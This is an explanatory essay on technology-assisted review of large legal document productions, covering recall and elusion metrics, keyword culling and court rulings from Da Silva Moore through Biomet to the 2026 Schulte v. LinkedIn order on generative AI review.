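# Technology-Assisted Review of Document Productions Too Large to Read

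## The problem of checking a large document production

Discovery, which English courts call disclosure, is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must give the other relevant documents on request. The requesting party writes down what it wants, and the producing party searches its own files and hands over what it finds. Lawyers call this set of documents the production. Plaintiffs and defendants both send requests, so most litigants play both roles. Similar procedures exist in antitrust and other regulatory investigations, freedom of information requests and commercial due diligence.

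In a large case there may be millions of emails, spreadsheets and text messages, far more than a team of lawyers can sensibly read. Many producing parties therefore use technology-assisted review (TAR), which is software that sorts documents based on human judgments about some of them or, more recently, on written instructions to a language model. Courts have accepted TAR since 2012. It is also called "predictive coding" and "computer-assisted review", and the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack proposed a common vocabulary to reduce the confusion in *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review* (2013). Much of the research on TAR is theirs, and they also hold trademarks and a patent on methods of this kind.

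The requesting party has never seen the files and relies on its opponent to search them, even though the opponent may well prefer that the requesting party find nothing.

### Who asks, who searches and who hands over

Most writing on the subject assumes American federal procedure. Under *Rule 34* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party may ask to inspect and copy documents in the other side's "possession, custody, or control". Without a request, *Rule 26* mainly requires a party to disclose what it may use to support its own case, so a memo fatal to the defence comes out only if someone asks for it.

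*Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) explains that a producing party in the United States must hand over every responsive document, meaning every document that falls within the request, even if it matters little to the outcome. "Relevant" is used here as a synonym for "responsive". Some other common-law jurisdictions require less. The Australian state of Victoria limits the duty to documents that a party relies on, that hurt its own case, or that hurt or support another party's case. In Germany, a litigant can demand only documents it can identify individually.

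Once the parties have settled what the request covers, the producing party decides whose mailboxes to copy, from which years and in which file types, and assembles a collection. It reviews the collection for responsiveness, then checks the responsive documents for privilege, which chiefly protects communications between lawyer and client. It may withhold privileged documents but normally has to list them in a log. The remaining responsive documents go to the requesting party, whose lawyers have to make sense of them.

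The law requires a reasonable search, at a cost proportionate to the dispute, but the search need not find everything. A lawyer for the producing party must certify the result. A court can punish a party for handing over too little or for burying the responsive documents under irrelevant ones.

This leaves the search to the party that stands to lose by it. There are decent reasons for the arrangement. The producing party knows where its files are, and an opponent who searched them would read privileged letters and private material it has no right to see. But the arrangement also creates an asymmetry that Oard and Webber regard as inherent in discovery. The requesting party must draft its request without access to the files, and the producing party then carries out that request on its opponent's behalf.

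Some producing parties have abused their position crudely. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) cites a case in which a company deleted thousands of emails expressly to keep them from the other side. It also describes a suit against the gun-maker Remington by families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting. The families complained that, after seven years of litigation, the company had sent them more than 18,000 random cartoons and 15,000 pictures of people go-karting, riding dirt bikes and socialising. This is the plaintiffs' account, but it illustrates how a producing party can hide a document by surrounding it with irrelevant material as well as by withholding it.

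Guha and colleagues expect the threat of sanctions to deter much deliberate concealment. Close calls are harder to police, and there are many of them. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, estimate from earlier retrieval research that if two competent reviewers each picked out 100 documents as relevant, the two sets would have only about 67 in common. A lawyer could resolve every such doubt in the client's favour without lying, and an outsider who looked at any one of the decisions would probably find it defensible.

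Nobody knows how often this happens. Courts seldom sanction lawyers for failures in discovery, and Guha and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the lack of any reliable way to measure compliance. If they are right, the small number of sanctions is weak evidence that lawyers comply.

### Why neither side reads everything

Junior lawyers reviewed paper files one document at a time, and this practice continued into the era of email at great expense. When Verizon acquired the telephone company MCI, 225 attorneys reviewed 1.6 million documents to meet a demand from the US Department of Justice. Oard and Webber report a rate of 14.8 documents an hour, at which one pass takes about 108,000 hours. They also report nearly 2,000 hours of work per attorney, which is inconsistent with that rate because it would imply a much slower pace. In a 2006 research exercise, the average rate was 24.7 documents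 an hour, with a range of 12.3 to 67.5 depending on the topic.

Document review accounts for 73% of the cost of discovery, according to a 2012 RAND Corporation report cited in the preface to EDRM's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019). Grossman and Cormack (2020) write in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that reviewing every email of even a single individual is typically infeasible.

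Producing parties can reduce the number of documents to review by removing duplicates, which made up 63% of the messages in one research collection of emails from the energy company Enron. They can also keep only documents that contain certain search terms, but this misses responsive documents that use other words. Even then, irrelevant documents outnumber relevant ones among those that reach reviewers, often by ten to one, according to Grossman and Cormack.

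The requesting party also faces a large amount of reading. At 25 documents an hour, one person would need 4,000 hours, or roughly two working years, to read a production of 100,000 documents, and much of it may have nothing to do with the points in dispute.

The producing party uses software to select the documents it must produce from the full collection. Its lawyers usually read the selected documents before handing them over. Where speed or cost matters more, as in some merger investigations, they may accept the software's classification without this review. The requesting party uses similar tools to examine what it has received and find the documents that will matter at a deposition or trial. EDRM treats analysis of an opposing party's production as a separate use, outside the workflow in its guidelines.

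When the producing party's software misses a responsive document, the requesting party bears the loss and may never learn of it. A document missed by the requesting party's own software can still be found with a better search later, because it is already in that party's database. No tool can help the requesting party retrieve a document it never received, but a tool might find signs of a gap. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a blog post from the trade association ACEDS, suggests that AI may make it easier for requesting parties to show that a production is inadequate.

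The selection works in a loop. People who know the case label some documents as responsive or not responsive. The software breaks each document into features, such as words and phrases, and finds which combinations tend to occur in the responsive ones. It then scores the unlabelled documents and ranks them from most to least likely to be responsive. Reviewers label more documents, often ones the software suggests, and the software ranks the remainder again. This continues until further rounds find few more responsive documents or the rankings stop improving. People then check a random sample, preferably one that includes rejected documents, to estimate how much the review missed. Products differ in how they choose documents for labelling, and a language model that works from written instructions can work with much less labelling, but the final sample serves the same purpose.

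### Measuring a review

Take a collection of 1,000 documents, of which 100 are responsive. The review selects 120 documents, and 75 of its selections are right.

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 75 | 45 | 120 |
| Not selected | 25 | 855 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

In a sample collection of 1,000 documents, 100 are responsive, and a review selects 120 documents, of which 75 are responsive. Prevalence, or richness, is the share of the collection that is responsive, which is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found, which is 75 in 100, or 75%. Precision is the share of the selected documents that are responsive, which is 75 in 120, or 62.5%.

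It is easy to do well on one of the two by giving up on the other. A review that selected all 1,000 documents would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. A review that selected a single obvious email would have perfect precision and a recall of 1%. Researchers often combine the two in a figure called F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, this comes to 68.2%. The harmonic mean is used because it stays close to the lower of the two numbers. The review that selected everything gets an F1 of 18.2%, while an ordinary average would have given it a misleadingly high 55%.

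The 880 documents that the review did not select are the null set, and the requesting party will not receive them. Elusion is the share of the null set that is in fact responsive: 25 in 880, or 2.8%. Elusion and recall describe the same 25 missing documents against different backgrounds, so an elusion of 2.8% can sound negligible when a quarter of the responsive documents are missing. To get from one to the other it is necessary to know the size of the null set and the number of responsive documents found. (The plain share of correct decisions is even less informative when prevalence is low. This review decided 930 of 1,000 documents correctly, but a review that selected nothing at all would have scored 900.)

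These measures apply to any method of review. Grossman and Cormack criticize a popular belief that lawyers can avoid recall and precision by sticking to manual review. The belief has some basis in past practice. Before TAR, according to EDRM, producing parties rarely offered statistics about their searches, and the receiving party could question a search only after showing that the response was inadequate.

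The example also assumes that somebody knows which 100 documents are responsive. In practice there is only a second reviewer's opinion, usually on a sample, and competent reviewers disagree. Every real figure for recall or precision is therefore an estimate measured against somebody's judgment.

### What the requesting party can measure

If the producing party sends all 120 selected documents, the requesting party can read them, count the 75 that answer its request and calculate that precision is 62.5%. (If the producing party's lawyers removed the 45 irrelevant ones first, precision will appear to be 100%.) The requesting party cannot calculate recall, because it would also have to count the 25 responsive documents it did not receive.

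If the collection had contained 300 responsive documents instead of 100, the requesting party could have received the same 120 documents, with the same precision, but recall would have been 25%. It could not distinguish the two cases by reading the production, because it would count 75 responsive documents in both. Even an accurate recall figure would not show which documents were missing. In the original example, recall is 75% whether the missing 25 are routine scheduling emails or the most damaging documents in the company.

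Even experienced searchers with access to the whole collection can mistake high precision for high recall. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 experiment in which David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals search documents about a train accident on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system. For each of 51 requests, the searchers refined their queries and read the results until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. Their precision was 79%, so most of what they saw was relevant, and they had little reason to suspect how much they were missing.

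Those searchers could at least have sampled the null set, the documents their queries did not retrieve. The requesting party cannot do this on its own, because the producing party keeps the null set. Any estimate of recall therefore depends on the producing party to draw the sample, and usually to judge the sampled documents, unless an agreement or court order gives someone else access.

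## What courts have accepted since 2012 and what must be disclosed

American judges have rarely opposed TAR since 2012, but they have disagreed about how much a producing party must disclose about how it trained the software and how well the software worked. The first federal ruling on review by generative AI, in June 2026, required the producing party to disclose very little.

### Da Silva Moore and the first approved protocol

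Many lawyers held back from TAR at first because no judge had approved it. Andrew Peck was a magistrate judge in New York, one of the judges who handle much of the pretrial work in federal cases. In October 2011 he published an article recommending the software for suitable cases. Four months later, Peck (2012) approved predictive coding in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, a suit by five women against the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, which they alleged paid and promoted women less than men. MSL had more than three million emails to search.

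Both sides accepted predictive coding in principle, and Peck added a footnote to correct blogs that said he had ordered it. The two sides disagreed about how MSL would use it. MSL first proposed to review and produce only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at about $5 each. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew how many important documents ranked lower.

The parties then drew up a review protocol, the agreement or court order that sets how a party searches, reviews and tests its electronic documents. MSL's lawyers first labelled 2,399 emails as relevant or not. These were drawn at random from the whole collection, and the sample was large enough to estimate a percentage to within two points at the usual 95% confidence level. The lawyers also labelled documents they found by keyword search and by their own judgment, and about 4,000 more found with keywords the plaintiffs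 had supplied. These documents formed the seed set, the first labelled examples from which the software learns.

The software scored every email from 0 to 100. In each of seven rounds, the lawyers would check at least 500 documents that the software suggested, correct the labels and retrain it. They would then draw another 2,399 documents at random from the rejected emails and look for relevant ones. MSL's lawyers would read everything the software predicted to be relevant, although MSL kept the right to ask the court for relief if this proved too expensive.

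MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document its lawyers looked at in the seed set, the seven training rounds and the final sample. This included the irrelevant documents, which the plaintiffs had to return afterwards. The plaintiffs could dispute any label, and they could ask for more rounds if the software was still producing odd results after the seventh.

Peck gave five reasons for allowing the method: the parties' agreement, the volume of email, the weakness of the alternatives, the cost, and the openness of MSL's process. The plaintiffs' agreement was limited, however. They signed the protocol because Peck had told them to submit a joint one, and they included in it their objection to the entire protocol. District Judge Andrew Carter upheld Peck's decision in April 2012, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Judge Allows Use Of Computer Software For Assessing Relevancy*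 (2012).

### A reasonable inquiry

The plaintiffs' main legal objection was that MSL's lawyers had to certify the production as complete and correct, which nobody could do for a search that left documents behind by design.

Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign every response to a discovery request, certifying a belief "formed after a reasonable inquiry" that the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome, given what is at stake in the case. The words "complete and correct" appear in a neighbouring paragraph, which covers only what a party must disclose without being asked. Peck held that the plaintiffs were wrong to rely on that paragraph. He added that no lawyer could honestly certify completeness with over three million emails, whatever the search method.

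They also argued that Peck should have tested the software under the rules for expert evidence, which keep unreliable science away from juries. Peck replied that those rules apply at trial. Whether a jury may see an email depends on the email itself, not on how MSL found it.

A stronger objection was that MSL had not said how many relevant documents in the final sample of rejected emails would count as a failure, so the plaintiffs could not know what result would show that the method had worked. Peck declined to set a number in advance. He wrote that a single "hot" document might justify retraining the software, while several that added nothing to the case might not matter. He called the objection premature and promised to supervise the process closely.

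That answer is reasonable if the requesting party can see the final sample, as the plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* could, and can point to a hot document and ask for another round. If the producing party does not share the sample, it alone decides whether its result is good enough.

### The producing party's choice of method

Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, approved a TAR protocol that two mining companies had agreed on. He called it "black letter law" that courts would permit a producing party to use TAR if it wanted to, and cited decisions from around the country. He also warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword search or manual review. If judges did so, he thought, parties would avoid TAR for fear of spending more on legal arguments about it than they saved by using it.

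One of the decisions he cited was *Dynamo Holdings*, a 2014 Tax Court case in which the Internal Revenue Service opposed TAR as unproven. The Tax Court judge observed that a court would not tell a party whether a paralegal or a senior attorney should review its paper files, and saw no reason to treat software differently. The IRS could return to court if it later had grounds to believe the response was incomplete.

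The same reasoning protects a party that refuses TAR. Pauline Hyles, a New York City employee suing the city for discrimination, wanted it to search with TAR, but the city preferred keywords. The city would have had to pay extra for TAR software, and it expected no offsetting savings because its own salaried staff would read the documents. It also doubted that the two sides could cooperate on a seed set. In *Hyles v. City of New York et al*, Peck (2016) gave "a decisive 'NO'" to the question of whether he could force the city to use TAR, although he agreed with Hyles that it was generally cheaper and better and wrote that he would have liked the city to use it.

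Peck relied on Principle 6 of the Sedona Conference, a legal institute whose guidance on discovery judges often cite. Under that principle, responding parties are "best situated" to choose how to search their own files. Peck said the law requires the results of the search to be reasonable and proportional but does not require a party to use the best tool. He acknowledged that TAR might one day become so common that refusing to use it would be unreasonable. If Hyles later showed that the production was deficient, the city might have to search again.

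A producing party knows its own files best, so it may also be able to predict which search method is more likely to find the emails it would rather not hand over. Under *Hyles*, it could choose the weaker method for that reason, and nobody could make it switch until the other side showed that something was missing. Nothing in the opinion suggests that New York City did this.

A party has less freedom to adopt TAR once it has signed an agreement to use another method. In *Progressive v. Delaney* (2014), the insurer Progressive had agreed to select documents by keyword and have lawyers review the hits, but then asked to review them with TAR instead. Judge Peggy Leen refused. She considered TAR far more accurate than human review or keywords and said she would readily approve a transparent protocol agreed by both sides, but Progressive would not start again and run TAR on the full collection.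 In the same year, a judge in Tennessee let the tyre-maker Bridgestone make a similar switch in its suit against IBM, but said he expected "full openness".

The English High Court approved TAR in 2016 in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*. Master Matthews (masters deal with procedure in the High Court) quoted a passage from the Irish case *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn*, and Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* reproduces it. The Irish judge had concluded that TAR is at least as accurate as manual review of large collections, and probably more accurate, and that no method is guaranteed to find every relevant document. A court in Victoria, Australia, also quoted *Quinn* in December 2016.

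These judgments rely on a small body of research, chiefly a 2011 article by Grossman and Cormack. *Quinn* quotes figures from a 2009 research exercise in which manual review averaged 59.3% recall and 31.7% precision, against 76.7% and 84.7% for TAR. Teams in such an exercise try to find as much as they can, so their results are good evidence that TAR can outperform manual review when the people running it want it to, but little evidence of how it performs for a party that would be content with low recall. Grossman and Cormack also cautioned that some technology-assisted reviews are better than others, as Peck noted in *Da Silva Moore*.

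### The dispute over seed sets

A requesting party wants to see the seed set because the software generalises from it. If a lawyer marks emails about a safety complaint as irrelevant, the software will tend to reject other emails about the complaint, including thousands that no lawyer reads. At a hearing in December 2011, Peck warned MSL's lawyers that they would have to hand over the seed set, including the documents marked irrelevant, so that the plaintiffs could object if they thought MSL was training the software badly.

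Honest mistakes have the same effect. In the Bridgestone case, Bridgestone had offered IBM the seed set. In January 2015, the parties told the judge that some seed documents listed as non-responsive were responsive. Peck's account in *Rio Tinto* does not explain how the errors arose.

Producing parties object that a seed set is meant to include irrelevant documents, which may contain business secrets or private correspondence that the other side has no right to see. They also invoke work product, the protection for material lawyers prepare for litigation. John Facciola and Philip Favro argued in a 2015 law review article that seed sets may qualify for this protection because a lawyer's choice of training documents may show which topics the lawyer thinks important. The argument is much weaker for documents that a computer has drawn at random, since nobody chose them. Peck suggested a compromise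 in his 2011 article, under which lawyers would reveal how they had labelled each document but would not have to explain why.

Lawyers for the two sides can also argue for a long time about individual labels, and every argument reduces the cost savings that TAR was supposed to bring.

Judges have divided on the question, as Peck's survey of the cases in *Rio Tinto* makes clear:

| Case | Treatment of the training documents |
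|---|---|
| *Da Silva Moore* (2012) | MSL volunteered them, with its labels |
| *Actos* (2012) | Experts from both sides labelled the seed set together |
| *FHFA v. HSBC* (2012) | Judge Cote ordered full access, except to privileged documents |
| *Biomet* (August 2013) | Judge Miller found no power to order disclosure |
| *Bridgestone v. IBM* (2014) | Bridgestone offered them, and the judge expected openness |

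In *Biomet*, a case about hip implants, the judge suggested that the company rethink its opposition to sharing the seed set, but he found no authority to compel disclosure. Discovery entitles a party to relevant documents, and much of what the plaintiffs wanted was irrelevant by the company's own account. A judge who orders disclosure has to treat the seed set as evidence about the search, even where its documents have no bearing on the case.

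By 2015, Peck was less insistent on disclosure of seed sets. In continuous active learning, reviewers read the top-ranked documents in rounds and retrain the software after each round, so the first few labels soon matter much less. He cited Grossman and Cormack's view that disclosing the seed set gives the requesting party "false comfort". He wrote that the requesting party could instead estimate recall at the end of the review, look for gaps in the production, and check samples of the documents rejected as non-responsive. Without the producing party's cooperation or a court order, it can only look for gaps. He did not have to decide whether disclosure was compulsory, because the parties had agreed to disclose their control sets, the random samples against which they would test the software. Four months later, in a further opinion in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* (2015), he appointed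 Grossman as special master, a court-appointed specialist, for TAR issues. He would have preferred the parties to agree on a specialist much earlier.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

The LinkedIn case brought the question of error rates directly before a judge. Subscribers to LinkedIn's paid Premium service sued in 2022, alleging that LinkedIn had monopolised professional social networking and overcharged them. After a proposed settlement failed in 2025, the parties agreed on 19 custodians, the people whose internal files LinkedIn would search.

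On 15 May 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings, which are combinations of search terms. It planned to discard documents that matched none of them, known as culling, and to put the remaining 204,444 through Relativity aiR, a generative AI review product built on OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft. Lawyers describe in ordinary language what counts as responsive. For each document, the model returns a recommendation, supporting passages and a rationale, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, which draws on Relativity's documentation.

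The plaintiffs asked for more information on 23 May. LinkedIn answered that it had used no seed or training set, that aiR would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each category of result. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) also places these details after the plaintiffs' request, but *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) dates all the disclosures to 15 May. Peck, by then a retired judge, was writing for the law firm DLA Piper.

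The plaintiffs then asked the court to make LinkedIn stop culling with search strings, run aiR on all the files of all 19 custodians, and disclose figures on how the review performed. The requested figures included estimates of elusion, the document error rate and the number of people checking the model's decisions. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three requests in an order signed on 30 June.

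The plaintiffs argued that culling with search strings "artificially" reduced the set of documents aiR would review. If the strings exclude a responsive document, no model can find it. But the plaintiffs had not identified a fault in any of the 25 strings, and Beeler wrote that their concern might have been warranted if they had shown the strings to be too narrow. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasoning at length. Two custodians' files came to about 800 gigabytes, so LinkedIn would have had to process several terabytes without the strings. She told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if they could not agree. By early August, ComplexDiscovery had found no report of a further order on the strings.

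Beeler refused to order LinkedIn to disclose the performance figures because the parties' protocol required it only to disclose that it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents. She classed aiR as "a form of Technology Assisted Review", so LinkedIn had met this duty by naming the tool and had gone beyond it by answering the follow-up questions.

Her other reason was the rule against discovery on discovery, which means demanding information about how the other side searched rather than the documents themselves. Following a 2024 ruling in *Taylor v. Google*, she held that courts disfavour such demands unless the requesting party shows a "specific deficiency" in the production, and that "mere speculation" is not enough. The only deficiency the plaintiffs had named was the size of the population, 204,444 documents, and she held that a number alone did not justify an audit.

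Peck describes *Schulte* as the first federal decision to accept generative AI making final decisions on responsiveness. The acceptance was tacit because, as he points out, the plaintiffs never challenged that use of aiR and Beeler never questioned it. She heard no evidence on the model's accuracy, and her order binds no other court. The order is better authority for the narrower point that a court will assess generative AI review by the same standards of reasonableness and proportionality as other methods. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) treats that point as central to the ruling.

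English law may be a little more cautious. In December 2025, the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*. According to ComplexDiscovery, which relies on a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the tribunal had in mind AI that assists human reviewers under rigorous checks, and doubted whether language models could handle a case that complex.

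There is a fair argument for Beeler's rule, since parties that relied on manual review never had to hand over error rates, and *Rio Tinto* warns against asking more of software. Any figure LinkedIn disclosed could also have started another dispute, over the sample size or the labels used to calculate it. But cost, a strong objection to processing terabytes of extra files, is a weak objection to providing the elusion estimate. LinkedIn had already promised to have people sample each category of result, presumably including the documents that aiR rejected. If those samples were random and large enough, the estimate would have taken little extra work.

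The refusal also denies requesting parties part of what Peck had offered them in *Rio Tinto* as a substitute for the seed set. With generative AI there may be no seed set to ask for, and under *Schulte* a requesting party cannot get the elusion estimate until it finds a specific fault in the production.

### Showing a deficiency without the figures

If aiR rejected 150,000 of LinkedIn's 204,444 documents (the actual figure is not public), an elusion rate of 2% would mean that LinkedIn was withholding 3,000 responsive documents, and a rate of 10% would mean 15,000. As with any production, the plaintiffs could not tell which rate was correct from the number of documents they received.

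They can look for traces of what is missing. An email may mention an attachment or a reply that never arrived, or a key person's messages may stop for a month. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing the production with other sources, tracking missing custodians and documenting absent threads. In *Hyles*, for example, the plaintiff claimed that she had emailed a discrimination complaint to a city personnel employee, and the city said no such complaint existed. Peck ruled that if the complaint turned up among Hyles's own emails, he would allow a targeted search of the employee's account.

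Such a check needs a document the requesting party already knows about. Employees suing their employer may remember emails they sent. LinkedIn's subscribers have never seen the company's internal correspondence, so they know of far fewer documents to check for.

Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) details the other rulings in Beeler's order, which applied different tests but give some idea of the proof she expected. The files of an executive who left in 2021 no longer existed, so the plaintiffs asked for those of an in-house lawyer who had worked on the same agreements. Beeler refused. She called the gap speculative because LinkedIn was already producing documents from five others in the business, and much of the lawyer's correspondence was probably privileged. The plaintiffs also wanted text messages, which their protocol excluded unless they could show good cause.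 They produced emails that referred to texts and a screenshot of texts about preparing for a quarterly business review. Beeler refused again because LinkedIn had already produced the final documents prepared for that review, and the texts were likely to repeat them.

The requesting party may also question witnesses about documents that ought to exist, though this has limits too. On 17 July 2026, in another ruling in the LinkedIn case, the court held that ten depositions were too few and twenty-seven too many, and that the plaintiffs could not question every custodian (Berman, 2026, *Ten depositions are too few for this case*).

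These methods probably catch scattered errors better than systematic ones. If a review misses a quarter of the responsive emails at random, most long threads will be missing some messages, and the surviving replies will show that those messages existed. If the written instructions to a language model omit a whole topic, the model may reject every email in a thread on that topic, leaving no reply to show that anything is missing. A producing party that wanted to hide something would therefore do better with a narrow instruction than with a careless review. A requesting party can sometimes meet the specific-deficiency test, but it is least likely to when a whole subject is missing.

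A surer way to get the figures is to negotiate for them before the review starts. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* advises parties who want such information to write specific disclosure duties into the protocol. Minerva26 describes a case in the same district, *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the parties agreed to exchange their prompts, validation calculations and elusion rates. Where a party combined search terms with AI review, the requesting party could sample the excluded documents. The parties in *Schulte*, a week apart from *Cerebras*, had agreed to very little disclosure in a 2023 protocol that nobody tried to amend. These different agreements make the two cases easier to reconcile than Minerva26 suggests when it describes them as opposite judicial instincts about whether AI review is a form of TAR.

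This advice works only if the producing party agrees to it. MSL had a reason to be open in 2012, because it wanted a judge to approve an unfamiliar method, and its openness helped persuade him. LinkedIn needed no such approval. Two companies that must both search large collections can still trade disclosures, but a class of subscribers has few documents of its own, so it has little to offer in return. Prosecutors are in a stronger position. Holland & Knight (2026), written from the perspective of companies under investigation, reports that prosecutors often demand details of TAR protocols and sometimes insist that a company run generative AI on its files before narrowing them with search terms.

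## Choosing which documents enter the review

Before anyone labels a document, the producing party decides which documents the software can search. It chooses custodians, systems and dates, and usually removes duplicates. Planning slides by e-Discovery Team (2015), a site for practitioners, also list file types, file size, non-text files and keywords as criteria a party may use to cull a collection before predictive coding starts. Reviewers can correct a bad label in a later round of training, but the software cannot find a document that was left out of the collection.

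### Custodians, systems, dates and duplicates

A company with thousands of employees will normally copy the files of a few dozen of them at most. If someone is left off the list, their email can often still be collected from other people's mailboxes, since both sender and recipient usually have a copy. Private notes, unsent drafts and messages among people who are all off the list are more likely to be missed. A producing party that wanted to protect itself could name the senior managers and omit the engineers who wrote to each other about a fault. The requesting party might then notice that the same few people are copied on many emails but have no files of their own in the production.

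The choice of systems can also leave out relevant documents. A company may search its email but not its chat application, shared drives or employees' phones. An email that refers to a conversation held elsewhere is a clue to the omission. A date range that starts a month after the first complaint will miss that complaint, although later replies may quote it.

Removing duplicates is the safest of these steps. The software computes a short code from the contents of each file, and files with identical contents get the same code. The party can then keep one copy and drop the others. Doing so mainly loses the record of who had a copy. A safety memo in the chief executive's mailbox may be stronger evidence than the same memo in its author's, so a careful party keeps a list of everyone who held each document.

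### Culling with search terms

Search terms carry more risk because they depend on guessing how people wrote. Employees use nicknames for projects, abbreviate, misspell, and write "the thing we discussed" when they are being careful. The producing party can ask its employees what terms they used, but the requesting party mostly has to guess. A producing party could exploit this by searching for a product's official name when everyone in the company used its code name.

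The main reason to cull is to save money. Each gigabyte costs money to process and load into review software, and vendors commonly charge a monthly hosting fee as well. Grossman and Cormack advise against keyword culling where cost allows, but they accept that some review platforms have capacity limits and that a search may be the only practical way to get documents out of a cloud service. Culling also keeps much plainly irrelevant and private material away from the lawyers.

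The oldest argument for applying search terms before TAR has become much weaker. When lawyers had to read every document that matched the search terms, discarding four-fifths of a collection saved four-fifths of the reading. TAR already spares them most of the irrelevant documents, so applying search terms first now saves mostly on processing and hosting.

However, search terms miss many relevant documents, and the Blair and Maron experiment is not alone in finding low recall. Grossman and Cormack cite results from the TREC Legal Track, a series of research exercises run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which search terms found on average 57% of relevant documents in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. They also cite a 2009 experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%. These figures vary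 too much to predict how a particular list of terms will perform in a particular lawsuit, which is a good reason to test the list.

A party that has to cull documents before the review can lose fewer relevant ones by choosing very broad search terms. These let through many more irrelevant documents than human reviewers could handle, but software can sort through them.

### Recall for the whole search

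Suppose a company's files contain 10,000 responsive documents. Its search terms match 7,000 of them, so the other 3,000 never enter the review. The software then finds 5,600 of the 7,000. The company can truthfully report that its review achieved 80% recall, because 5,600 is 80% of 7,000. But the requesting party receives only 56% of the responsive documents in the company's files.

The general rule is to multiply:

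recall of the whole search = recall of the search terms × recall of the review

Each percentage has to refer to the responsive documents left after the previous step. If lawyers read the software's selections and wrongly reject some responsive ones, the result must also be multiplied by the lawyers' recall. Grossman and Cormack calculate that three steps with 70% recall each leave 34% of the responsive documents. With three steps at 85%, the result is 61%, and dropping the search terms raises it to 72%.

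The product should also include the share of the company's responsive documents that the chosen custodians hold, although a party usually can't measure it. If that share is 90%, the 56% above falls to about 50%. A party can estimate the recall of its search terms by sampling the documents they rejected, but it can't sample other custodians' files if it never copied them.

A recall figure is hard to interpret without its denominator. Producing 80% of the responsive documents in the review set can be very different from producing 80% of those in the whole collection, and a party that reports only "80% recall" has not told the other side which it means.

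### The Biomet order

The best-known dispute over using keywords to cull documents before TAR arose in *Biomet*, a hip-implant litigation. Biomet had collected 19.5 million documents, or six terabytes according to Morgan Lewis (2013). It used keywords to cut them to 3.9 million, removed duplicates to reach 2.5 million, and then applied predictive coding to those. The plaintiffs' steering committee wanted Biomet to go back and run predictive coding on all 19.5 million, with lawyers from both sides training the software together.

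Judge Robert Miller of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana refused in April 2013. His ruling, *Order Regarding Discovery of ESI* (electronically stored information), gives Biomet's estimates from random samples of its documents. Biomet estimated, with 99% confidence, that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the unselected documents were responsive. It also estimated that between 1.37% and 2.47% of the original collection was responsive.

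Miller did not convert these percentages into numbers of documents. The keywords rejected 15.6 million, so the arithmetic is as follows.

| | Low estimate | Midpoint | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents among the 15.6 million rejected | 86,000 | 147,000 | 207,000 |
| Responsive documents in all 19.5 million | 267,000 | 374,000 | 482,000 |

At the midpoints, the keywords missed 147,000 of 374,000 responsive documents, or 39%. Their recall was therefore about 61%. If the predictive coding then found 80% of the responsive documents that the keywords had captured, the whole search would have found 49% of all responsive documents.

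Pairing the lowest estimate in one row with the highest in the other gives a range of 18% to 78% for the share left behind, although the extremes are unlikely. Backstop LLP's *Federal court approves pre-predictive coding keyword filtration based on faulty math* (2013) warns of a loss of over 80%, slightly above the top of that range.

Biomet's keywords also let through many irrelevant documents. At the midpoints, only about 6% of the documents they kept were responsive, yet they excluded about two-fifths of the responsive documents.

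Miller accepted the search anyway. He wrote that he had to decide whether Biomet's procedure met its obligations and whether it had to do more, not whether predictive coding would have been the better method from the start. Biomet expected to spend between $2 million and $3.25 million in total, and starting again would add a cost in the "low seven-figures". He thought the tests suggested that starting again would find a "comparatively modest number" of documents. Even with hundreds of plaintiffs and a very large sum in dispute, he could not find that the likely benefit justified the expense. He said the plaintiffs would have to pay for the wider search if they wanted it.

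Miller was also unimpressed by the plaintiffs' evidence. They argued that keyword searches find less than a quarter of relevant documents, while predictive coding finds 75–95%. He traced the 75% to an article about a target that defendants in another case had proposed, and could find no source for the 95%. He also doubted that the older research on Boolean searches, which combine terms with words like "and" and "or", applied to modern keyword searches. His doubt was mistaken, since keyword culling is nearly always Boolean.

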